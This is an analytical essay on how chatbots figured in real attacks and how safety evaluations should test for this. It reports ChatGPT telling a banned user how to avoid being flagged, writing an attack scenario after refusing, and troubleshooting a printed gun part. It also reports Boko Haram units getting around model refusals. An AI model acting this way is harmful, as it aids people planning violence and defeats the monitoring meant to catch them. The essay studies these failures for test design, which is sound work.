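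The Las Vegas bomber carried out the attack five days after questioning a chatbot. Another half a day of reading would probably not have stopped him, since he was about to drive from Colorado to Nevada with a bomb. The delay would have mattered even less to the Palm Springs bomber, who had almost four months. The time saved is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot made the difference in either case. It would be stronger evidence if the attacker were impulsive and might have lost interest after an hour of bad search results.

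Correcting a person's mistakes differs from saving them reading time, because its value doesn't depend on how much time they have. One correct answer to "why didn't this work?" could matter more than hours saved on reading. No published evidence shows that either man asked such a question or got such an answer. The reply to the public-availability argument therefore shows that a chatbot can help with public information, but not that one helped these two men much. People who cite the Las Vegas case as proof of uplift are claiming more than anyone has shown. Measuring chatbots against search, as the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark attempts to do, is a better way to find out how much they help than arguing over the logs.

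Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised an objection that holds even if the uplift was zero. She told the Review-Journal that some of what ChatGPT provided seemed like the kind of thing a developer would want it to "just shut down". She argued that if OpenAI intends its model to withhold dangerous information and the model supplies it anyway, that is bad in itself, because the company's controls don't work as intended. Her objection concerns the model's disposition to answer, and it matters beyond Las Vegas because a company that can't control answers about easy subjects has given people little reason to trust its control over hard ones.

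Her point fits some of the 22 questions much better than others. Hunters and target shooters have ordinary reasons to ask what they may buy in a particular state, so a chatbot that refused all 22 would refuse many lawful customers. McMahill said he didn't think the soldier's questions could have raised any flags before the explosion. That may be too pessimistic, since ChatGPT refused one of them when the reporter asked it.

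### What a test writer can use

The Las Vegas case is more useful for writing tests than the Palm Springs one, mainly because police released the soldier's questions. He asked about the law, shopping and anonymity as well as explosives, and an evaluator can reasonably base a test's range of subjects on his. But one man's questions are too little evidence to estimate how often attackers ask about each subject.

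Tom's Hardware counted at least 17 prompts in the exchange within an hour, written in simple English and without wording meant to get around a refusal. Many of these questions deserve an answer when asked alone, and a single-message test should score an answer as correct. An evaluator could instead give a model a similar series in order and record whether and when it becomes more careful. To detect over-refusal, the evaluator would also need a comparable series from a lawful user, such as a sport shooter planning a trip through several states.

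A scoring program that searches for cautionary language might record a reply as a refusal even if ChatGPT opened with a warning and then supplied the technical information the soldier wanted. OpenAI mentioned warnings but didn't say where in the replies they came, so the evaluator should write examples of refusals and of answers that open with a warning, and check whether the scorer can distinguish them.

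The reporter's experiment was a rough version of a replay test, in which evaluators put a real attacker's questions to a model. A better one would use the model version the attacker used, ask each question several times and have a specialist grade the answers for accuracy. It would provide much weaker evidence about newer models. The questions have been public since January 2025, so a developer may have trained a later model to refuse them, and that model might still answer them if they were reworded. To test newer models, evaluators should write new questions on the same subjects and keep them private.

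Evaluators can't replay the Palm Springs chatbot exchange, because officials disclosed its subject and date but not the wording, the answer or the program used. The case does offer a more realistic user than the beginner working alone whom evaluators mostly picture. This bomber allegedly had a collaborator, a supply of materials, somewhere to experiment and several months. Someone in that position could use a chatbot to understand why an experiment had gone wrong, and a test should cover that kind of request. But the published account doesn't show that he went back to the chatbot after 22 January, so an evaluator who writes such a question should label it as invented.

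## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the record of a long conversation

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then drove to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educator before killing herself. She had been discussing violence with ChatGPT for at least eight months. A journalist has read much of those conversations, including ChatGPT's replies. Investigators have not published ChatGPT's replies in the Las Vegas or Palm Springs cases.

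### From the ban to the attack

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account for scenarios involving gun violence, and human reviewers examined it. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, says about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The company closed the account but did not call them. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning".

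The shooter continued using ChatGPT through a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that she told ChatGPT about the ban and said she had described herself attacking a real shopping mall, though she claimed the scenario was made up. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI would flag such messages and advised her on how to avoid being flagged in future. In August, ChatGPT refused to write a scenario about an attack on a college campus, then wrote one anyway and estimated the casualties.

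Mother Jones described in a second report how the conversations included practical questions about guns from September. The shooter asked how to check that a part worked in her gun. A week later she uploaded a photo of a part she had made with a 3D printer, and ChatGPT complimented her on it. About six weeks later, she said the part was failing. ChatGPT suggested a cause and offered to work out a solution if she gave more details. In December she asked about printing an accessory for a rifle. ChatGPT said it could not help with building firearms and gave her some general information, but soon afterwards it answered the question and made a recommendation.

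On the day of the attack she asked about the times at which school shootings happen. Those were her last exchanges with ChatGPT.

### How the record became public

Both reports are by Mark Follman, the magazine's national affairs editor. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) quotes him as saying he reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history. For the first report, he also relied on three sources with knowledge of the matter, who spoke anonymously because the investigation was still open. He has not said who gave him the material, and CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) was right to warn readers of that.

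Other evidence supports parts of his account. O'Leary's letter confirms the ban and the second account. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington State for allegedly conspiring with the shooter, and the criminal complaint lists the same kind of printed rifle accessory that she had asked ChatGPT about. According to the complaint, the two also discussed schools and shopping malls as targets, as she had with ChatGPT. But the complaint doesn't mention ChatGPT, so it can't confirm the wording of any reply. People outside the case also can't tell how typical the published exchanges are, since a reporter choosing from thousands of messages will naturally choose the most alarming.

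OpenAI did not answer Follman's questions for either report. It replied most fully in court in November, when it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the company argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to alert the police. The company added that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account had fallen from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November.

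The provincial government and the school district, which are among those suing, say the record contains more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. Press reports don't explain why this differs from OpenAI's count. OpenAI may have counted only the user's messages, but adding one reply to each would bring its total to little more than 20,000. The two sides may also have counted messages from different accounts.

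The shooter asked about the rifle accessory in December, after her use had dropped, so she was still preparing even though she was writing less. A monitoring system that judged risk by the number of messages would have rated her safer in the last three months of her life than in the summer.

On 3 December the judge refused to keep most of the disputed material secret. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she ordered the parties to file the lawsuits publicly by 8 December, allowing them to black out only one name and any operational instructions for making explosives or other weapons. The rule is sensible for the public, but it limits what outside evaluators can learn. Everyone will be able to read the passages about the shooter's state of mind, but not the blacked-out passages that a specialist would need to judge the quality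 of ChatGPT's technical advice.

### What the gun advice may have added

In the exchange about the failing part, a chatbot diagnosed a fault in something a person had tried to make. That kind of exchange was missing from the two bombings of 2025. According to the criminal complaint, the accused also said that the shooter used some of her parts and accessories in the attack. This connects a question to a weapon more closely than anything published about Las Vegas or Palm Springs.

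No expert has publicly assessed ChatGPT's diagnosis, and nobody has shown that the shooter followed it or used the part she asked about. She had made the part before she asked how to fix it, so she could already do a fair amount without that advice, and other hobbyists could probably have answered the question. Follman's sources told him that she carried a shotgun and a modified semi-automatic rifle. If so, she could probably have attacked the school without any printed parts, although better parts could have made the attack worse.

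Prosecutors say an alleged co-conspirator also gave the shooter advice, as well as money, during the last six months. *Roommates agree to supervise alleged B.C. mass shooting co-conspirator if released* (Charlebois, 2026) reports that the two exchanged nearly 74,000 texts, more than twice the larger estimate of the ChatGPT record. The accused has pleaded not guilty, and her lawyers say the government has misread the texts. A trial is due in December 2027. If it establishes what advice she gave, it may be easier to judge how much ChatGPT could have added.

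Threat assessment specialists, who try to identify people likely to commit violence, told Follman that chatbots are far more efficient than ordinary searches for gathering tactical information. They see cases that the public doesn't, so their opinion deserves some weight. But they have not compared similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot, and one cautioned that individual cases don't prove the technology alone can cause violence.

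### Scoring one message, then the whole conversation

Many of the shooter's questions would have looked ordinary on their own. People who print things have parts that fail, and gun owners want their guns to work. In March 2026 Follman asked ChatGPT how to keep a common rifle working reliably and got a detailed list of tips, as Mother Jones reported the following month. He presented this as a weakness in the safeguards, which it is if the person asking is planning a massacre, but refusing everyone who asks would be over-refusal.

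The following invented example shows what a single-message test such as the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark would miss. It has five messages from one user over 14 weeks.

| Week | Subject of the message | Scored alone | Scored with the earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company closed his other account over a story about shooting people at his old workplace | A concerned reply passes | A concerned reply passes |
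| 3 | Which 3D printer suits a beginner | An answer passes | An answer passes |
| 6 | Whether printed rifle accessories are legal where he lives | An answer passes | An answer passes, since it may keep him within the law |
| 10 | Why a printed part keeps breaking | An answer passes | The model should find out what the part is for before it helps |
| 14 | When the shifts change at his old workplace | An answer passes | An answer fails |

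A model that replies kindly to the first message and helpfully to the other four scores five out of five when each message is tested separately. It fails when the whole conversation is tested, because by week 14 the man has written about shooting his former colleagues and the model still tells him when most of them will be in the building.

The messages are much stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and such users are 200 times as likely as others to send the first message. That message alone raises the chance that the user is planning an attack to about 1 in 5,000. Suppose attackers are only five times as likely to send the three messages about printing, because hobbyists who ask one such question tend to ask the others. Those three messages alone raise the chance to 1 in 200,000. The question about shifts means almost nothing by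 itself, but suppose that, among users who have already written about shooting people at that workplace, attackers are 50 times as likely to ask it. Together, the messages multiply the odds by 200 × 5 × 50, or 50,000, which raises the chance from one in a million to about 1 in 21.

These figures are guesses, and real ones would be hard to obtain, but they illustrate how five messages can be alarming together even when the worst of them, read alone, would justify very little. Acting on the sequence would still mostly affect harmless people, who would make up 20 out of every 21 senders. Some would be novelists, and some would be angry about losing a job and have a new hobby. A 1 in 21 chance that the sender is dangerous is easily enough for the model to stop helping and for a person to read the conversation, but it is much less clear that it is enough to send police to someone's door.

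As with the Las Vegas questions, the evaluator also needs a comparison conversation from a lawful user, which here can be the same conversation without the first message. A good model would answer all four questions in the comparison version and be more careful in the original. A model that refuses in both versions is reacting to the subject of guns, and one that answers everything in both is ignoring the threat. The evaluator can also vary the number of ordinary messages between the threat and the later questions to see whether the model loses track of it.

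Deciding how much text the model should receive is harder. A chatbot's reply depends on that text, which usually includes the current conversation and may include some details from older ones. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used her second account for months, and the published reports don't specify which of her earlier messages ChatGPT received when she asked about printed parts. If it received none of them, even a model that passed every whole-conversation test might have answered her. In that case, only a system that examined the whole account could have connected the two subjects.

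Long conversations are also hard to replay. Each user message is partly a response to the model's last reply, so the user's script may stop making sense when a different model answers differently. An evaluator can give the new model the old conversation, including the old replies, and score only what it says next. This is cheap and repeatable, but the new model may be more likely to keep helping if the transcript shows 40 messages in which it appears to have helped already. Alternatively, a person or a second model can play the user. This is more realistic, but every run will be different, so the evaluator needs many of them.

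Follman tried a rough version of the second method in April 2026, posing as someone planning a mass shooting and talking openly about copying an earlier school shooter. He reported that ChatGPT occasionally refused but gave him "an alarming range of help". This is better evidence of a serious weakness than his rifle question because the conversation made the intent plain. He described no comparison conversation, so the result doesn't show whether or how much the talk of violence affected ChatGPT's answers.

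### Technical help and missed warning signs

People who blame OpenAI for the Tumbler Ridge shooting usually claim either that ChatGPT gave technical help with guns or that ChatGPT and the company both failed to act properly on signs that the user meant to hurt people. Either failure can happen without the other. A chatbot could refuse every question about gunmaking while its developer ignored a user who kept describing a massacre, or a developer could promptly report a dangerous user after the chatbot had already given them useful technical help.

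In December 2026, 21 American prosecutors sent AI companies a letter that treats dangerous information and signs of dangerous intent separately. According to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, the prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information such as how to modify guns illegally. They also want human review of high-risk conversations and a "crisis protocol" for any user who shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent.

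A knowledge evaluation can measure technical help, both what a model knows about gunmaking and what it will provide. It does not measure whether the model would notice a threat, because a model can know little about gunmaking and still be good at recognising danger, or know a lot and be bad at it. Measuring a model's disposition to respond to signs of intent requires testing it on whole conversations.

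Neither kind of test covers how the company monitors accounts and acts on what it finds. OpenAI's automated system found the first account in June 2025, and people read it. The dispute is over what they decided next, and a model that knew less about guns would not have changed their decision. The second account is harder to judge because, as Follman told CTV News, OpenAI has not said whether its systems ever flagged it. The company needs either better detection or an explanation of why a flagged account stayed open, and outsiders would have to audit its records to find out which.

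OpenAI had serious reasons to be cautious about calling the police. It told CityNews (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026) that unannounced police visits can distress people and that reporting users raises privacy concerns. With the invented figures above, reporting everyone who sent the five messages would mean 20 needless visits for each real attacker. The company has nonetheless changed its position, and O'Leary's letter says that its criteria now account for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would report the June account if it found it today. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (DW).

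That change weakens one of OpenAI's arguments in court, at least as a point about safety. If a user can be dangerous without naming a target, the absence of the school's name from 10,000 messages is only weak evidence that the user was safe. Whether the law required OpenAI to act is a separate question.

The lawsuits also claim that ChatGPT "deepened the Shooter's violent fixation", which OpenAI denies. If the claim is true, this influence may have mattered more than any advice about printed parts, because it would have affected whether she attacked at all. A knowledge evaluation can't detect this kind of influence.

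### The Florida State University shooting

The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 shows that gunmaking knowledge may have little to do with a case. The accused, a 20-year-old student, allegedly killed two people and wounded several others at the student union. He has pleaded not guilty.

The record in the FSU case is fuller and easier to trace. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) says the local prosecutor's office released more than 13,000 messages, dating back to March 2024. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) counts more than 6,600 from the user, which fits the larger figure if ChatGPT replied to nearly all of them. Follman read all of the user's messages for the Mother Jones article, so his account depends less on someone else's selection.

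Over nearly three hours on the morning of the attack, the student asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings. The reported firearms questions were about guns he already had, including how to operate them, and the manufacturer's manual would have answered most of them. A quick answer could still be of some use to someone who doesn't know how his own gun works and is minutes from using it. One of his two guns failed. He also asked when the student union was busiest, which any student might want to know, and ChatGPT told him.

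His other messages showed intent much more clearly than his technical questions did. That same morning he had asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university. Over the previous year he had written repeatedly about suicide and asked about earlier massacres. OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the attack in late April 2025, but has not said whether its systems had flagged it before. So when its staff debated the Tumbler Ridge account that June, the company knew that at least one person accused of a mass shooting had used ChatGPT.

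Even a perfectly designed evaluation of gunmaking knowledge would have nothing to score in the reported exchanges. The morning's questions would make a good conversation test, though, because they fit into one sitting and the danger is clear without older messages.

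## Collections of incidents and interviews with former militants

A chat log shows only what one attacker asked. Before basing a test on it, an evaluator would want to know whether other attackers ask similar questions, whether they use the same chatbots, and whether attackers outside North America use chatbots too. Several research groups now collect such cases, and one researcher has interviewed people who say their armed group used chatbots.

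In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, in which Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova analysed twelve violent plots where chatbots had supported the plotters. They focused on Europe and North America and on operational use, meaning help with preparing violence. They left out the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda, which is sensible because an evaluator of weapons knowledge can learn very little from propaganda.

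Even a simple rule like this leaves some doubt about the total. ICCT says it has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 but analyses twelve, perhaps because one falls outside that region or period. Entries can also lack detail. ICCT's opening example is a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning", but the details are still secret, so an evaluator can count the case but can't write a test question from it.

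### Why the totals differ

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, keeps a larger list. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that it contains more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. Adam Hadley founded the organisation and directs its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, so he has an interest in people taking the problem seriously, though that doesn't make his count wrong.

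His total dates from July 2026, three months before ICCT published its twelve, so growth in the number of cases can't explain why his is more than twice as large. The difference is partly geographic, because the tracker includes cases from outside Europe and North America, such as the explosion near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. A worldwide list could also include a case from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, that ICCT's regional focus would exclude. In that case, Israeli prosecutors charged a 16-year-old with attempting to attack officers at a police station after consulting ChatGPT.

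The lists also differ in the kinds of violence they cover. ICCT counts terrorist and extremist plots. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, describes the tracker as covering public cases of "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence". Mass violence could include a school shooting by someone with no political cause, which ICCT might leave out. The broader rule is probably better for an evaluator, since a gun works the same way whatever the asker's motive.

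Compilers also have to decide when two events count as one case. The AI Incident Database groups an incident with an earlier one, as a "variant", if both involve the same AI system, causes and harms. If its editors applied that rule strictly, ten similar plots with the same chatbot could appear as one incident. The rule is useful for listing the ways AI goes wrong but not for estimating how often attackers use AI.

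The figure of 70 deaths needs more careful interpretation than the number of cases. The tracker links these deaths to cases of operational assistance, but the total doesn't show how much the assistance mattered. An attacker who asked a chatbot when a building was busiest and one who asked why a gun kept jamming could add equally to that total. A few deadly attacks also account for much of it. The Red Fort attack killed 11 people, so removing it would reduce the number of cases by about 3% but deaths by about 16%.

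### Red Fort

Red Fort is also the clearest example of how a collection can overstate what a chatbot did. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) reports that India's National Investigation Agency filed a 7,500-page chargesheet over the explosion. The agency alleges that one of the accused, whom it describes as the "in-house engineer" of an al-Qaeda offshoot, asked ChatGPT about building rockets and explosives and tested rocket devices in forests in Kashmir. These allegations have not yet been tested in court.

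The explosion that killed 11 people came from a car bomb, not a rocket. Some knowledge of explosives applies to both, so ChatGPT's answers may also have helped with the car bomb. To establish that, investigators would need to show who designed the car bomb and which answers the designer used.

The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (OECD, 2026) has a summary labelled as AI-generated. According to that summary, the misuse of ChatGPT "directly contributed" to the explosion. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a man accused over the attack had asked ChatGPT about rockets. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding more carefully, as research on bomb-making "before" the explosion. But readers can easily take "before" to mean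 "for", especially under that headline.

A compiler who works from summaries can therefore record a causal link that investigators may not have established. A wrong date could also lead a careless compiler to enter the same attack twice. Small Wars Journal, for example, dates the explosion to November 2024, a year too early.

Other entries concern alleged plots that may not have been real. The AI Incident Database includes the case of a Tunisian man whom French authorities charged in 2026 with planning an attack on the Louvre. He denied it and said he had been curious. The entry labels its claims as alleged but still lists the museum and its visitors among those harmed. If a court acquits him, the maintainers of every collection that counted his case will need to notice and correct their records.

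### Who gets counted

Most cases become public only when police arrest someone or seize a phone, and they or the prosecutors then mention the chatbot publicly. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) examined a cluster of violent extremist incidents from 2025 and 2026 and found that the usual monitoring missed the AI use in nearly all of them. Police who watch public channels and run informants can find someone boasting on a forum but don't see the questions he types into a chatbot at home.

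For this reason Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a "lagging indicator". They reflect what people did months or years earlier, and only in cases that led to a charge. He expects the true number to be much higher than his 30, and he is very likely right. The collections probably leave out most of the people who asked a chatbot about weapons and then lost interest, as well as anyone who used one privately and left no readable device.

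It doesn't follow that chatbots are causing more attacks than the collections suggest. Suppose 40% of a country's population uses chatbots, and chatbots have no effect on anyone's chance of carrying out an attack. About 40 of every 100 attackers would be chatbot users, and many of them would have asked about the attack, because people ask chatbots about whatever is on their minds. A researcher could compile their alarming chat logs and add up the deaths, even though chatbots had caused none of them.

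The list would also grow as chatbots became more popular. If the share of the population using them rose from 20% to 40%, the number of attackers using them would double from 20 to 40 without any attack becoming easier. This is a problem for claims about trends. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes research by Broekaert and Webber, who found a significant increase during 2025 in documented plots involving commercial AI tools. The plotters used them to speed up learning and planning, visualise scenarios and get interactive guidance. Chatbot use was growing generally that year, so an increase was to be expected and is weak evidence that chatbots were making plots more dangerous.

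Publicity adds a further distortion. Of the 40 chatbot users in the example, suppose police recover readable devices from 30 and publicly mention a chatbot in 15 cases. Suppose also that 95 of the 100 attackers used a search engine, but reporters mention it in only five cases because it is unsurprising. Newspaper readers would then see chatbots mentioned in three times as many cases as search engines, although fewer than half as many attackers used them.

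A better collection could, in principle, say something about uplift. Imagine 1,000 people planning attacks, of whom 400 use chatbots. If 10% of users and 10% of non-users go on to carry out an attack, there will be 40 attackers who used chatbots and 60 who didn't. If chatbots raise the users' rate to 15%, there will be 60 of each, and the share of attackers who used chatbots will rise from 40% to 50%. More generally, if *b* is the share of planners who use chatbots and *s* is the share of attackers who do, then

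*p₁ / p₀* = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

where *p₁* and *p₀* are the success rates with and without a chatbot. In the example this is (50/50) ÷ (40/60), or 1.5.

Neither collection provides *s*, because both list only cases that involved AI. Estimating *s* would require a list of all attacks, such as ISD's list of 74 attacks and disrupted plots in the United States in 2025, and a record for each one of whether police searched the devices and what they found. A case in which police searched thoroughly and found no chatbot use would be as informative as one in which they found a long conversation.

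The value of *b* is even harder to get, and the estimate of uplift depends heavily on it. People who plan attacks may be younger than the general population and spend more time online. If 50% of them use chatbots, rather than the population's 40%, then a 50% share among attackers implies no uplift. Even with both figures, the comparison would work only if the planners who used chatbots were otherwise like those who didn't. The chatbot users might be more determined, or they might have had no one else to ask.

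The collections are a good source of subjects for a test, but they don't support reliable estimates of uplift. Tech Against Terrorism's list includes at least 11 tools, which is a good reason to test more than the two or three most popular chatbots. Twelve plots or 30 cases are also enough to show that the Las Vegas case was not isolated.

### Interviews in northeast Nigeria

Interviews can uncover chatbot use that never reached a court. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published results from her interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* says that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people from the movement's two main factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. She averaged about two interviews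 per person, which gave her some opportunity to check whether their accounts changed.

Few researchers could have conducted these interviews. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes her as saying that it still took "a lot of trust building" to get people to talk. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says that she asked who had introduced the militants to AI, how they used it day to day, and how they dealt with safeguards.

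Former members told her that both factions had used chatbots for weapons work. According to HSToday, the factions used them to identify captured military equipment, troubleshoot weapons and refine explosive devices, and one man said the group's bombs became more powerful as a result. The factions also asked chatbots for tactical advice before and during operations and used them to review failed attacks. The tools the former members named included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

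The former militants described an organised effort to use chatbots. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, and one session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up special units to question the chatbots, pass advice to commanders and manage paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves and had to send their questions to a commander or a unit member. Chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, but trained users said they could often get help anyway.

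One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Michael Kenney argues that written instructions can't replace practice, but if the fighter is right, a chatbot can supply some of what bomb-makers used to learn from their mistakes. However, his group already had practice, materials and places to test things, so his remark doesn't show that a beginner could get the same benefit alone.

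### What the interviews can support

The study is strongest in its evidence that the factions used chatbots for more than propaganda. Several people from two rival factions described similar systems of training sessions, subscriptions and restricted access, which would have taken some coordination to invent. The claims about what the chatbots achieved are weaker. HSToday reports that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

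The man who said the bombs had become more powerful was interviewed years later, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement depended on a chatbot. Boko Haram had been making bombs for more than a decade, and foreign trainers were visiting its camps. Juelich herself thinks that knowledge of AI spread along the same routes that had long carried weapons skills between armed groups. A visiting trainer could have improved the bombs without a chatbot, or could have used one to find an improvement they would have managed anyway.

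Another former fighter said that the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. AI may have contributed to that change, but a commander who has just lost nearly a third of his men has an obvious reason to try a smaller force without being advised to.

Because access to chatbots was restricted, some fighters sent their questions to a commander and knew only what he told them, which may not have been what the chatbot wrote. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They were more likely to have seen the replies, so their accounts of weapons work deserve more weight than those of ordinary fighters. But nobody has published chat logs that would let an expert check whether the advice was correct.

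Former militants may also have reasons to distort their accounts. Some may want to impress a researcher who is interested in AI, and others may find it easier to say that a machine designed a weapon than to say they did. People who left the group, survived and agreed to talk could differ from those who stayed. Juelich's long experience probably helped her notice invented stories, but it couldn't restore details people had forgotten.

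The dates are also a little uncertain. Juelich (2026) says in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that she held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, which is better evidence than Small Wars Journal's statement that most took place in 2023 and 2024. ADF Magazine says that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, but HSToday reports that some of them described training sessions running into 2025. Either some left later than ADF Magazine suggests, or part of what they said about training was second-hand.

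If most of the experience dates from 2024 or earlier, it concerns models that developers have since replaced several times. The study doesn't assess whether the group's ways of dealing with refusals would still work. Some summaries omit such qualifications. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's report as saying that users circumvented "some safeguards", whereas ICCT's analysis says the research demonstrates how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails".

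The interviews are most useful for test design in their description of the users. According to the interviewees, Boko Haram had trained specialists who shared what they learned and kept trying after a model refused. Juelich wants developers to test their safeguards against groups like this. This is reasonable even if the interviewees exaggerated the benefits, because testers can measure whether the safeguards hold without knowing how powerful the group's bombs became.

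### Efficiency or transformation

Two months before Juelich published her study, three security researchers at Coventry University argued that people were overstating the danger. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, published in the journal *CTC Sentinel*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) conclude that generative AI makes some existing terrorist activities faster and cheaper, but that there is little evidence so far that it gives terrorists significant new abilities.

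They base the argument on the idea of an affordance, which is what a tool allows a particular user to do, whether or not the designer intended it. A tool that appears to help but doesn't, such as a chatbot that confidently gives wrong technical advice, has a false affordance.

The three researchers combine two earlier lists of the features that make a technology attractive to terrorists and reduce them to capability, availability and effect. Capability here means what the technology can do for the terrorist, which is broader than what a model knows. Chatbots do well on availability because they are cheap and easy to use, though only 13% of people in Chad had internet access in 2025. On capability, the researchers accept that AI can speed up propaganda and research on targets, but they think the case that it could help create new attack methods is mostly speculation. Terrorists usually innovate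 by finding new uses for ordinary things, and rarely by working at the frontier of science.

They also warn against what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it. They point to earlier fears about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, which helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and about cyberterrorism, which has yet to produce a destructive attack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists were using knives and vehicles. When governments devote money and attention to countering AI-enabled terrorism, they have less for other counter-terrorism work.

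This is a valuable corrective, and the history of the Red Fort case shows how such a cascade could start. Others share much of this view. CSIS, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to reinforce existing trends more than create new forms of terrorism. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, object to the habit of treating extremists as quick and skilled adopters of every new technology.

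But "limited evidence" can mean that researchers found little or that few of them looked. Glazzard and colleagues mention a systematic review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism, only one of which considered what terrorists gain from easier access to information, and only in passing. They also cite an unpublished paper by Thomas Hegghammer, a specialist on jihadism, who observed that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Juelich's interviews are evidence against his observation, at least for Boko Haram. Her account also suggests that an armed group can get around poor internet access, since one connected unit can serve many fighters who are offline.

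Their argument is also weaker for ordinary bombs and guns, because their examples of speculative threats are mostly novel methods and chemical, biological or radiological weapons. An attacker with an ordinary bomb or gun needs a method that works, even if it isn't new. If AI makes a familiar bomb more reliable, an evaluator would count that as uplift, though the three researchers could call it efficiency. So one can accept that AI has not transformed terrorism and still think a weapons test should measure how much it helps attackers.

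Hadley replied in the same journal in July. He agrees with nearly all of the reasoning but says it leads to an unintended conclusion. If terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and hard to detect, they should find an open-weight model attractive once someone has removed its safeguards and it runs on a private computer, where no company can close the user's account or read the logs. This is a fair inference about what would attract terrorists, but it is not evidence that many of them use such models, and Hadley acknowledges that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. His tracker would have trouble showing whether many do, because such private use is the least likely to become public.

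He also argues that a model can help a self-radicalising person through many small corrections and encouragements that add up over a long conversation, rather than through one decisive secret. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a person has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is about 35%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each step to 93%, the overall chance rises to about 48%, although no single answer made much difference. If bad advice lowers the chance at each step to 87%, the overall chance falls to about 25%. Whether the small nudges help or hurt therefore depends on how accurate the advice is, which neither Hadley's cases nor the Boko Haram interviews establish.

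The Coventry researchers worry that AI-enabled terrorism will draw resources away from more pressing threats, and Hadley makes the same argument about work on AI escaping human control, which in Hadley's view draws them away from terrorism, fraud and child sexual exploitation. Better measurement would help settle how much attention AI-enabled terrorism deserves, and the expense would probably be much smaller than the losses from giving it too much or too little.

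### Getting the evidence to evaluators

Evaluators now learn about most incidents from the news. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) proposes a dedicated channel for this information. Nathan Heath runs an AI safety company and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant, so he knows the field but might also benefit from his own recommendations. He points out that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't treat terrorism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of CBRNE weapons.

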